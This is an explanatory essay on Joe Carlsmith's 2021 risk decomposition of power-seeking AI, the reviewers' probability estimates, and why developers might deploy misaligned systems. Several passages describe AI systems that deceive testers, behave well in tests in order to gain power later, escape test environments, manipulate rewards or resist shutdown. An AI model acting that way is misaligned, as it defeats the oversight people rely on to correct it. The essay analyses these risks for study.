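# Pre-2023 estimates that AI developers would deploy misaligned systems, compared with what developers did in 2023–2025

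## What did Carlsmith's 2021 risk decomposition claim?

Risk decomposition is a way of estimating the chance of an event that can happen only through several steps. An analyst gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Before 2023, several writers used this method to estimate the chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI. Among other things, they had to estimate how likely developers were to deploy systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

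The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*. He wrote it for the "Worldview Investigations" project at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. He announced the draft on 28 April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he asked for feedback and described the contents as his own rough, unstable views, not the institution's. A more formal version followed in June 2022. In March 2023 he wrote in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that an abridgement would appear in an Oxford University Press collection.

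Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long. The estimate excludes deliberate misuse of obedient AI systems and accidents in which no system tries to gain power.

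### The terms

Carlsmith uses "alignment failure" to mean unintended behaviour caused by a problem with a system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. In a March 2022 talk, which he published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he compared an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who cleverly steals the company's money. The thief is competent but is trying to do the wrong thing. By the same test, a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned.

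Carlsmith was concerned with what he called APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but models only the game, so it does not qualify. A set of programs that together ran a company's long-term strategy could qualify as a whole even if no single program did. Carlsmith deliberately kept these requirements low and accepted that some APS systems might pose little threat.

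Carlsmith's argument concerns one kind of alignment failure, misaligned power-seeking (he shortens "power-seeking" to "PS"). Suppose engineers want a program to send electricity to two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one because its objectives are faulty. People may be harmed, but the program has not tried to gain resources or control. If it broke into other computers to get more processing power, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid, that would be misaligned power-seeking. A system is practically PS-misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it would actually receive once deployed.

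Whether a system is practically PS-aligned depends partly on the system and partly on what the developer does with it. An office assistant that would copy itself to an outside server if it found an administrator's password is practically PS-aligned as long as it never finds one. If it gets access to company files that contain a password, it becomes practically PS-misaligned, though the system itself has not changed. A developer can work on the system's objectives or restrict the situations it encounters, and Carlsmith thought that doing more of one could reduce the need for the other.

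Carlsmith defined deployment as the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. By this definition, a company has deployed an unreleased model if its engineers act on the model's designs. Carlsmith treated deployment as a single moment for simplicity, but noted that it is often gradual. OpenAI, for instance, first gave a limited group access to its language model GPT-3 and later ran a wider service that it still controlled. Carlsmith also allowed for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a test environment and gains influence.

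A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. A traveller might estimate a 20% chance that the first flight is late, and a 70% chance of missing the connection if it is. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The 70% applies only if the first flight is late, and readers of Carlsmith's numbers can easily overlook this kind of condition.

### The six premises and their product

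Each credence below (a degree of belief, stated as a probability) assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
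| 3. Alignment difficulty: practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
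| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

For premise 1, Carlsmith relied on expert opinion and on forecasting work by colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Premise 2 uses "incentives" broadly. For example, if people will pay for tables and flammable ones are the cheapest to make, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be as happy with fireproof ones. He gave premise 2 a probability of 80%. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs, which do not together form a planning agent, will be good enough for most work.

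Carlsmith found premise 3 the hardest to assess. He expected it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation, because machine learning selects systems by their measured performance and gives developers no direct control over their objectives. But he could imagine developers meeting the lower standard of a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually encounter. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance, unless a system was successfully deceiving its testers. He therefore gave the premise a probability of 40%.

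The damage threshold in premise 4 is $1 trillion, which is large but not catastrophic for humanity. Carlsmith put Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so the threshold is about six times that, and he cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The threshold applies to the total damage from all the misaligned systems, so many medium-sized incidents could reach it without any single disaster. Carlsmith gave premise 5 only 40% because damage on that scale is still far from the loss of human control. He had not thought very much about premise 6.

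### How firmly Carlsmith held the numbers

Carlsmith did not think he had formulated his six premises "with adequate precision to really 'forecast'" in the sense that matters for prediction markets, where someone must be able to settle the bets afterwards. No referee could rule on whether aligned systems had proved "much harder" to build, or whether a misaligned one had looked "superficially attractive". He gave numbers anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" can mean almost anything, and numbers let readers say where they disagree.

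Carlsmith's own estimates also varied widely. When he put low and high values into each premise, the product in the April 2021 draft ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%; he later raised the low end to about 1%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day. The method produces such swings because it multiplies the premises' probabilities, so small changes compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of premises 2 to 5 doubles the product, to about 10.4%. By his 2022 talk, Carlsmith had become more worried about those four premises, and his overall estimate was above 10%.

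Splitting an outcome into steps may also make its estimated probability too low, a problem the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each additional step lowers the final estimate. They also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Someone estimating premise 5, for example, should picture a world where power-seeking AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, but may picture today's world instead.

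Readers pressed this point as soon as the draft appeared. Rob Bensinger replied to Carlsmith that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed very high to him. Gregory Lewis answered that good forecasters often break questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the argument requires several separate things to go wrong, but warned that estimating each step separately will miss a cause that drives several of them. Commercial pressure is an obvious candidate, since it could make a doubtful system tempting, get it released and then slow its withdrawal.

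Carlsmith anticipated the objection and included a shorter version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.55%, again about 5%. This agreement is only weak evidence against the objection, because he had tried to make his answers consistent across the versions and said he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also acknowledged that the product is a lower bound on the risk he was describing, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

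### Where the deployment claim sits

None of Carlsmith's premises states that developers will deploy a system despite warning signs, meaning evidence of misalignment that they had before deciding to release it, and he gives no probability for that claim. Several premises each cover a different part of it.

Premise 3 covers the temptation to deploy systems that are misaligned but still look attractive. Its wording allows for decision-makers who do not know that anything is wrong, so it could fit a company that trusted clean test results as well as one that read alarming results and released the system anyway. Premise 2 is also relevant. When Carlsmith first lists the premises in the 2021 draft, he describes incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but where he gives his 80% estimate, he writes only "build".

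The act of deployment is in premise 4, where a single number covers both the release and the damage. In his 2022 talk Carlsmith paraphrased the premise as "we will, in fact, deploy misaligned systems", followed by failures at a serious level. It is useful to separate these into a deployment step, the chance that misaligned systems go into use, and a harm step, the chance that they then cause damage on the trillion-dollar scale. He scored neither, but his 65% limits both:

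deployment step × harm step = 0.65

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is the product of a deployment step and a harm step, so each must be at least 65%. If the deployment step were 90%, for example, the harm step would be about 72%. His estimate therefore implies at least a 65% chance that misaligned APS systems would be deployed if premises 1 to 3 held. The chance that premises 1 to 3 all hold and misaligned systems are then deployed is lower, between 13.5% (the probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold) and 20.8% (the probability that premises 1 to 3 all hold). These figures do not distinguish developers who knew their systems were misaligned from developers who did not.

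Carlsmith treats warnings as a reason to doubt premise 4. He expected a good number of "warning shots", his term for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems, and premise 4 can come true only if people respond to them inadequately. Premise 5 covers what happens after serious harm. By then, companies could recall products and governments could ban some uses, so the 40% includes a judgement about whether people would keep running such systems once the damage was plain. The three-premise version uses a single figure of 20% for everything from deployment to catastrophe.

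Later writers have had to separate out the deployment claim themselves. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad labels Carlsmith's fourth premise "Power-Seeking", with no mention of release. He states "Misaligned Deployment" separately, as the claim that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. Thorstad restates the premises without their conditions. This is harmless for his purposes, but it would mislead anyone who applied the 65% to his versions.

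His main complaint about the deployment claim is that "misaligned" can mean too little. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but the release of many such systems would be neither surprising nor dangerous. This objection is stronger against loose versions of the argument than against Carlsmith's, because the systems in premise 3 must be liable to seek power in situations they will really meet, and those in premise 4 must go on to do so and cause enormous damage. Carlsmith's 65% therefore leaves out a great many faulty releases.

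## Why did Carlsmith expect misaligned systems to be deployed?

Carlsmith opens his discussion of deployment with the good reasons developers usually have not to release dangerous products. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he argues, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. In his 2022 talk, he imagined a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat as soon as it arrives. The manufacturer would notice before selling any robots, or would recall them soon afterwards, so most cats would survive.

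Failure is also expensive. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Sometimes a failure would endanger the developers themselves. Everyone who helps to create a doomsday virus, for example, has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. These incentives raise the question of why anyone would release an AI system that will try to seize power.

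Carlsmith replies that these incentives mostly remove systems whose faults are easy to see. An assistant that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Something like misalignment also made GPT-3 less useful. It had learned a good deal of basic medicine, but users struggled to get at that knowledge because OpenAI had trained it to predict text, not to help them. Developers have good reason to fix a fault like that, but much less reason to hold back a system that works well and behaves properly in tests but would seek power in some situation it meets later. If premise 3 is true, that kind of system will be much easier to build than a properly aligned one.

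### How a developer decides

Carlsmith imagines a group of decision-makers with an APS system that is ready for release. The system is practically PS-misaligned, though they may not know it. They can release it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be aligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case.

Developers' confidence that a system is aligned depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are and how closely the tests resemble real use. Developers who have already seen alignment failures will look for more of them. A system that manipulates its tests can make its developers more confident than they should be.

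The possible gains from deployment include profit, prestige, power for the company or its country, and the thrill of scientific progress. Some decision-makers will want to cure diseases or solve other social problems. Others will want to keep up with a competitor or release a system before someone else releases a similar one. Decision-makers' reasons not to deploy include an unreliable product, lawsuits, regulation, a damaged reputation, and the harm that a failure could do to them, their families and everyone else.

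Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and calls it a toy model, since few organisations decide by explicit calculation. It translates into a short formula. Let p be the probability that the decision-makers give to the system being aligned. Let A be the value they expect from release if it is aligned, M the value if it is misaligned, and W the value of their best alternative, such as six more months of testing. They release the system if

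p × A + (1 − p) × M > W

In an invented example, releasing an aligned system is worth A = 10 to the developer, releasing a misaligned one is worth M = −20, and waiting is worth W = 5. The developer will release the system only if p, the probability it assigns to the system being aligned, is above about 83%. A developer that is 90% sure expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from releasing the system, which is more than the 5 it would get from waiting.

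Developers may release a misaligned system because they overestimate p, either because their tests are poor or because the system has misled them. They may also estimate p realistically and release the system anyway because M does not look bad enough to them. M can even be positive. Carlsmith points out that a system that will seek power later may be profitable or socially useful in the meantime, and its developers may expect to contain any trouble or think it will be small and rare. A warning sign should lower p, but it prevents a release only if p falls below the developer's threshold, which depends on money, rivals and conscience as well as on the evidence.

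It also matters when a system first meets an input that would lead it to seek power. If this happens during testing, the developer still has control and can correct the fault, and some tests will try to provoke this behaviour. But Carlsmith gives two reasons why testing may miss the fault. The system may recognise the test and behave well until it has more influence. Or it may be genuinely well behaved in testing, then change when release brings new situations, opportunities and abilities. He adds that the better a system can predict the consequences of its actions, the fewer revealing mistakes it will make, unless detection methods also improve.

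### What pushes developers towards release

Carlsmith identifies four risk factors, the first of which is harm to other people. In the example above, M = −20 counts only the losses that the developer cares about. If M is −200 when everyone's losses are counted, the release that was worth 7 to the developer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 to the world. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and Carlsmith compares them with carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitters.

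The comparison with emissions is imperfect because an AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it, while emitters suffer little from their own emissions. Carlsmith thinks this danger deters developers less than it seems to. One release may add very little to the risk of catastrophe, so the developer has little personal reason to hold back, but small risks add up over many releases. Some people will also knowingly risk their lives for power, a cause or a scientific discovery, especially if they think the risk is small. He suggests that military conflict could lead some actors to accept such a risk.

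Competition reduces the value of waiting. If a rival is about to release a similar system, a developer that spends six more months testing may lose its lead. In the example, if W falls from 5 to 1, the developer needs to be only 70% sure that its system is aligned, instead of 83%. Time and money spent on alignment also can't be used to make systems more capable. A developer that would have been careful may therefore cut its safety work, and its rivals may respond by cutting theirs, until each company has to accept more risk or stop competing.

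Carlsmith did not think that developers were bound to deploy misaligned systems. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet the industry has not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure have set a minimum standard. He left open whether AI would have a similar standard.

Carlsmith later described the incentives more precisely in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which argues that an AI race may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. He imagines a country that puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. That country has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing.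 But if the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a better place in the new world order may not be worth that.

On these numbers, two countries that trust each other can both slow down without being forced to, but only if both believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a country or company that thinks the alignment risk is imaginary may race regardless of what others do, and may not even want an agreement to slow down. The competition argument therefore depends heavily on what the least worried participant believes.

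In November 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, an AI developer, to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he thought the technology Anthropic was developing had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence under those conditions was that someone else might build it anyway, and that a better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. His 2021 report had described how careful people might come to take part in a race they would rather stop.

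His next risk factor is the number of developers. Once a few actors can build APS systems, more will probably be able to over time, and they will differ in judgement, values and legal constraints. Some will be overconfident about alignment, and others will care more about power than about harm to strangers. To use invented figures, if ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice the chances would not be independent. For example, if alignment turned out to be easy, it would probably be easier for everyone.

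Carlsmith mentions the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. Likewise, the first company to release a risky system may be the one that has most underestimated the risk. If that company gains ground by spending less on safety, cautious companies might release systems that fail their own standards, reasoning that a competitor's would be worse. Or they might keep to their standards and fall behind, which would leave the most powerful systems with the least careful developers. Carlsmith allows that responsible companies may instead gain an advantage by attracting more money and talent.

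The reason he discusses at most length is that misaligned systems could be useful. He imagines scientists who genetically engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees will design vaccines, find cures for cancer and plan military campaigns if the rewards are right. But they have no particular wish to help humans, and would take power if it brought them more food and entertainment.

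Carlsmith thinks that people would find it increasingly hard to leave the chimpanzees alone. In a new pandemic, there would be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Politicians who refused their advice would lose elections to those who took it, and companies and armies would face the same choice. Even if the chimpanzees were safely contained at first, wider use would give them more chances to seek power. Everyone in the story knows what the chimpanzees are like, so it illustrates how people might knowingly release something dangerous. It is not evidence that AI systems will have similar motives, because Carlsmith assumes the chimpanzees' motives. Support for that claim has to come from premise 3.

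Deception makes the problem of usefulness worse. An APS system with long-term objectives may want developers to release it, because release would give it more influence. It would then have reason to perform well in tests, appear aligned and even appeal to its testers' concern about the moral treatment of AI, whether or not that concern was justified. Humans will be watching for this, and Carlsmith expects weaker systems to show crude versions of it, much as children tell lies that adults see through. But catching children's lies is poor preparation for catching the lies of an adult much cleverer than you.

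The other factors in Carlsmith's case could lead to the release of misaligned systems even if none of them deceived its testers. When he discusses premise 3, he calls deception "a fairly specific behavior", because the system must care about what happens after its release, have enough to gain from deceiving people and avoid discovery. Other AI systems might also help people detect deception.

### Why warnings may not be enough

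Ben Garfinkel, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that gradual progress should make the danger manageable. He reasoned that if AI systems were going to fail in alarming ways, people should see signs of it well before the failures became catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing. Carlsmith partly agreed. He expected early systems to make detectable attempts to lie, escape from test environments, gain unauthorised access to resources or manipulate their rewards. He wanted these warning shots to come while systems were still weak and researchers had time to respond.

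But people can see a problem and fail to solve it, or settle for a remedy that hides it. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer that penalises a system for lying. This may teach the system only to avoid lies that the developer can detect, and the training itself may help it learn which lies those are.

Successful alignment can also be hard to tell apart from better concealment. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved, because the systems will be better at predicting which attempts at power-seeking humans would notice and stop. Developers might conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were not clever enough. A period without warning shots is consistent with both successful alignment and hidden danger, and Carlsmith gives no simple way to decide between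 them.

Some developers may carry on even if everyone accepts the warnings, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or are willing to accept it for profit, power or a competitive advantage. Carlsmith could imagine people using existing systems at a time when almost every reasonably cautious developer knew that those systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances. Asked about this in 2022, he said he did not expect the world to be taken by surprise: "My guess is actually people are quite aware." He added that they might keep going anyway.

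Carlsmith compared the deployment of misaligned systems with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, he noted, the problem was still getting worse. Many countries and companies contribute to it, some deny the evidence, and those who cause the harm have little incentive to stop.

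Carlsmith acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and direct than harm from climate change, and easier to trace to a particular company. Each of these differences would make a strong response more likely. Climate change shows that decades of warning can fail to produce an adequate response, but the differences make it a weak guide to how often this will happen with AI. When an audience member suggested in 2022 that Covid-19 had been a useful warning about pandemics, Carlsmith was doubtful, because people he knew who worked on preventing the next pandemic were disappointed by what governments had done.

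### Why 65%, and why not more

Carlsmith puts premise 4 as high as 65% because the estimate is conditional on premises 2 and 3, which he thinks make serious failures much more likely. He adds that less responsible actors will probably start using the systems despite the risk, and that others will feel pressure to do the same.

He gives three main reasons for the remaining 35%. One is that people may heed the warning shots, since societies have sometimes held back from powerful technologies. Accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Countries have built and used fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and have largely refrained from human cloning. A frightening enough AI failure might lead to a worldwide ban on some systems.

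Such a response would be harder if capabilities advanced very quickly, since there would be less time to learn from each failure. It would also be harder if safe systems cost much more, or did much less, than risky ones, a difference Carlsmith calls an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, developers who chose safe systems would be at a disadvantage against those who chose risky ones, including when using their own systems to defend against misaligned ones.

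Another reason for doubt is that misaligned systems may be too limited to cause so much damage. Their abilities might be narrow, or they might have short time horizons. A system that cares only about the next five minutes has little reason to accumulate resources for a plan that will take years. Finally, companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent trillion-dollar failures, including market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for others.

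Carlsmith thinks these reasons are more likely than not to not be enough. There are many developers, he is pessimistic about international coordination, and the largest harms from failure would fall on future generations, whose interests no developer has to take into account. Some of his reviewers were far more worried than he was about the overall risk, and others were far less worried.

Not all of the three reasons apply to deployment. A developer may still release a misaligned system with limited abilities, and it may cause damage well below a trillion dollars. Such a case counts toward the 35% even though the system was deployed. Carlsmith did not divide the 35% between his reasons, but any share he assigned to cases like this raises his implied probability of deployment above 65%. If that share were 10 percentage points, for example, the implied probability would be 75%.

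### Expectations that can be checked

Most of Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that nobody had built in 2021. But he also made four general claims about how developers and their tests would perform, and these can be compared with events:

1. Ordinary testing will reveal many alignment problems before release, unless a system is successfully deceiving its testers.
2. Developers will not deliberately release systems that blatantly misbehave, because such systems are not useful.
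3. Less cautious developers will use risky systems first, which will put pressure on the others to follow or be left behind.
4. Some developers will release systems that they know to be misaligned, or possibly misaligned, because of competition, costs that fall on others or a lack of caution.

The second and fourth claims are compatible, but the boundary between them is unclear. A chatbot that insults every customer clearly falls under the second. A coding assistant that does excellent work but tries to get around its restrictions in a few tests could fall under the fourth if its developer releases it anyway. Carlsmith does not say how often or how badly a system must misbehave before the misbehaviour counts as blatant.

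He also gives no frequencies or dates for any of the four. "Many" problems could mean most or a modest fraction, and "some" developers could mean one or nearly all.

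## What probabilities did other forecasters give before 2023?

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's draft, and most of them gave their own probabilities for his premises. Carlsmith (2021) published ten of the reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, then added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

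The reviewers filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form with a short summary of each part of the draft, a question about whether it was persuasive, and a space for a rough probability. Their answers are not independent of Carlsmith's, because the form repeats his figures near the end. Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted 40% for premise 3 and 65% for premise 4.

The form has no question about deployment alone, so the nearest figures are the scores for premise 3 (alignment difficulty) and premise 4 (trillion-dollar failures). The reviewers who scored them include AI researchers (Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda) and philosophers (Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace). Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research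 team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2).

| Reviewer | Premise 3, if 1 and 2 hold | Premise 4, if 1 to 3 hold | Premises 3 and 4 together, if 1 and 2 hold | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 65% |
| Lifland (published October 2022) | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 30% |
| Levinstein (published July 2023) | 65% | 80% | 52% | 12% |
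| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 44.1% | 9% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 2% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 65% | 26% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | none given | over 80% | – | under 0.001% |

The median of the eleven reviewers' scores on premise 4 is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. This match is not independent support for his estimate, because the middle score is Aschenbrenner's, and he took it from Carlsmith. The scores range from 10% to 95%. Without Aschenbrenner's score, the median is 71.5%. If Levinstein's score is also excluded because his review came out after 2022, the median is 63%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their median is little evidence of what AI researchers in general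 believed.

### Why equal scores can mean different things

Scores on premise 4 are conditional on premises 1 to 3, and the reviewers disagreed about how likely those were. Wallace gave premise 4 the highest score, 95%, but his probability that premises 3 and 4 both hold is less than half of Kokotajlo's. He gave only 30% to premise 3, that alignment would be much harder, because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems without learning a good deal about how to shape their goals.

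Garfinkel's and Anonymous 1's estimates have almost the same product, 7.5% and 8%, but for different reasons. Garfinkel thought alignment would probably not be very hard, but that if it was, there was an even chance of trillion-dollar failures. Anonymous 1 thought alignment would probably be very hard, but that people would nearly always prevent failures on that scale.

Each reviewer's probability for premise 4 is also a minimum for their probability of deployment, as it was for Carlsmith. That minimum is 95% for Wallace and 90% for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Seven of the eleven reviewers gave premise 4 more than 50%, so they thought deployment was more likely than not if alignment proved hard.

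A low score on premise 4 doesn't put an upper limit on the probability of deployment. Anonymous 1's 10% could mean a 10% chance of deployment followed by certain disaster, or an 80% chance of deployment followed by a 12.5% chance of disaster. High scores therefore imply that the forecaster expected developers to deploy misaligned systems, but low scores may reflect doubt that disaster would follow.

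### What the reviewers expected of developers

Anonymous 1, an engineer, expected people to notice warning shots and correct the systems involved before damage reached a trillion dollars. The engineer also thought developers might need better control over how their systems make decisions just to make them more capable, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment. Anonymous 1 found Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will ever be able to build an APS system. A small group is easier to regulate, though Carlsmith expected the group to grow over time.

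Aschenbrenner thought society was, if anything, too cautious about new technology. He pointed out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, no country in 2020 ran human challenge trials, which would have involved deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. He thought the first country to do so could have had a vaccine at least six months earlier and gained a large advantage over its rivals. Nor did any country let companies sell vaccines on the open market before regulators approved them. He wrote that everyone held back even though every argument about competitive pressure applied.

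The vaccine example is a good one, because competition is central to Carlsmith's case for deployment. But vaccine makers needed a regulator's approval to sell a product, while AI developers in 2021 decided for themselves when to release a model. Carlsmith answered that people were not always so careful, and gave the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

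Aschenbrenner was optimistic about caution but still agreed with Carlsmith's number for premise 4, because he was thinking mainly of the harm step. He found damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a great deal of damage without AI. He also imagined a much less frightening kind of release than Carlsmith did, in which the misaligned systems people deployed would be only subtly misaligned. His example was an AI that understands what GDP is and maximises it, and so neglects opera.

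Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots or correlated with them, and that there were many ways suitable warning shots might not happen. He was also pessimistic about how people would respond to them. Nanda thought Carlsmith's draft focused too much on rational cost-benefit decisions and too little on biases, and wanted him to make warning shots a separate variable.

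Nanda's suggestion would have produced the number that is missing from all these estimates. Let w be the chance that the world gets a clear warning shot, d the chance that developers deploy misaligned systems despite it, and c the chance that they deploy them if there was no warning. Then

deployment step = w × d + (1 − w) × c

With invented values of w = 80%, d = 50% and c = 90%, the probability of the deployment step is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%. If developers respond better to warnings and d is only 20%, it falls to 34%. How developers behave after a warning is direct evidence about d, but none of the twelve reviewers gave a value for it. Nanda's 63% is for premise 4 as a whole.

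Carlsmith had tried to answer an argument Garfinkel made in 2020. Garfinkel changed his mind most in response to the discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned, particularly the chimpanzee story. He still gave premise 3 only 15%, because he thought training could remove the worst behaviour fairly easily.

Garfinkel imagined an AI system whose trainers penalise many forms of violence and also penalise going through a door marked as a fire exit. If the training environment has only one such door, the system may later go through other fire exits because it has not learned the general rule. That is misalignment, but it gives no reason to expect violence, which the trainers punished consistently. Garfinkel thought it an open question whether dangerous AI is more like a plane crash, which engineers must work hard to prevent, or like exploding trousers, which take no special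 effort to avoid.

Carlsmith liked the comparison but said he was less worried about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about trainers rewarding good behaviour that came from bad reasoning, as when a system behaves well now to gain power later. The two therefore disagreed about how reassuring a clean training record is, since Garfinkel's optimism depends on trainers being able to see what they need to punish.

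Thorstad gave 0.1% for a similar reason. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that most objectives give a capable system reason to seek power. If that idea were false, misaligned systems would be common but mostly harmless, and it would matter much less how readily developers released them.

Two more reviewers worried about scenarios that the premises don't describe well. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that humans would voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Lifland pointed out that developers might deploy systems that are not even superficially attractive, which premise 3 leaves out. Carlsmith had discussed such cases with another reviewer, Nate Soares, including a system escaping from its developer, someone building and releasing one out of scientific curiosity, and developers making mistakes even though alignment was easy. Carlsmith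 did not think such cases accounted for most of the risk. They still matter for judging developers' conduct, because releasing an obviously faulty system through haste or carelessness reflects badly on developers but does not count towards Carlsmith's 65%.

### Soares's expectation of incompetence

Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he assigned probabilities to the three premises of the shorter version of the argument: 85% that APS systems become possible by 2070, 95% that aligned ones are much harder to build, and 95% that deployed misaligned ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

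Soares also ran through the six premises quickly, and gave 90% to premise 3 and 95% to premise 4, or 85.5% for the two together. The table omits these figures because he called them off the cuff and was not thinking of quite the same systems as Carlsmith. He had in mind any AI that could reason long and deeply enough to do something like design deadly nanomachines.

Soares thought the wording "superficially attractive to deploy" hardly mattered, because he expected developers to deploy even systems that looked bad. In one of his scenarios, an AI system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing. Critics warn that the retraining has only hidden the behaviour from shallow tests, but the developers carry on. In another, the employees who see the danger have too little influence to stop the project. In a third, a government already has a copy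 of the code and is using it recklessly, so the team decides that releasing its own system is less risky than holding back.

Carlsmith found the third scenario "pretty imaginable" but doubted the first. He thought that if the head of a leading AI company saw a system writing detailed plans to kill everybody, the reaction would be much bigger than a decision to retrain it. He was less sure about milder misbehaviour, and thought the intensity of competition would matter. He also argued that incompetence can help, because people may slow down for poor reasons, such as clumsy suspicion of a strange technology or overreaction to a small accident.

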